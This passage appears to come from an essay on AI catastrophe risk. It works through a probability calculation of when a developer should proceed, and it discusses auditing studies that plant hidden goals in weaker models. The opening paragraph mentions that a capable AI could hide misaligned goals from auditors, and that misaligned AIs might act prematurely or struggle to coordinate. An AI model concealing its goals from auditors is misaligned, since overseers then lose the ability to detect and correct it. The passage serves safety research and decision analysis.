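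Researchers can study parts of this problem early by planting hidden goals in weaker models and asking auditors to find them. If auditors repeatedly missed the planted goals, that would be strong evidence against relying on auditors with a powerful model. Success would be weaker evidence in their favour, since a more capable AI could hide its goals better than the researchers had hidden the planted ones. Karnofsky thinks a few misaligned AIs might also reveal themselves by acting too soon, because those at different companies might have trouble coordinating.

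### How much evidence the example group needs

The example group can apply the calculation at the start without settling the whole debate. It only needs to know whether p, its own chance of causing a catastrophe, is below r × q, the chance that a rival causes one if the group holds back. Suppose p is 20% if the hopeful view is right and 90% if the pessimistic view is right. If the group considers the two views equally likely, p is 55%.

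With the figures used at the start, the threshold is 72%, so going ahead would already lower the total risk. Two independent observations that each favoured the pessimists by 7 to 4 would raise p to about 73%, just enough to reverse that conclusion. But if an international agreement lowered the threshold to 27%, the group would need four independent, equally strong observations favouring the hopeful view to bring p just below it. The same four would move someone with Soares's 90% confidence in ruin to roughly even odds.

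The group may not be able to reach four. The six observations aren't independent, because a company whose managers welcome bad news will probably find problems sooner, keep more of its promises and accept more outside checks. The group also can't confirm in advance that its methods work on a system strong enough to take over, which is the most important technical observation. And it would be judging its own pauses and promises, so it should ask people outside the project to choose the percentages before anyone sees the results.
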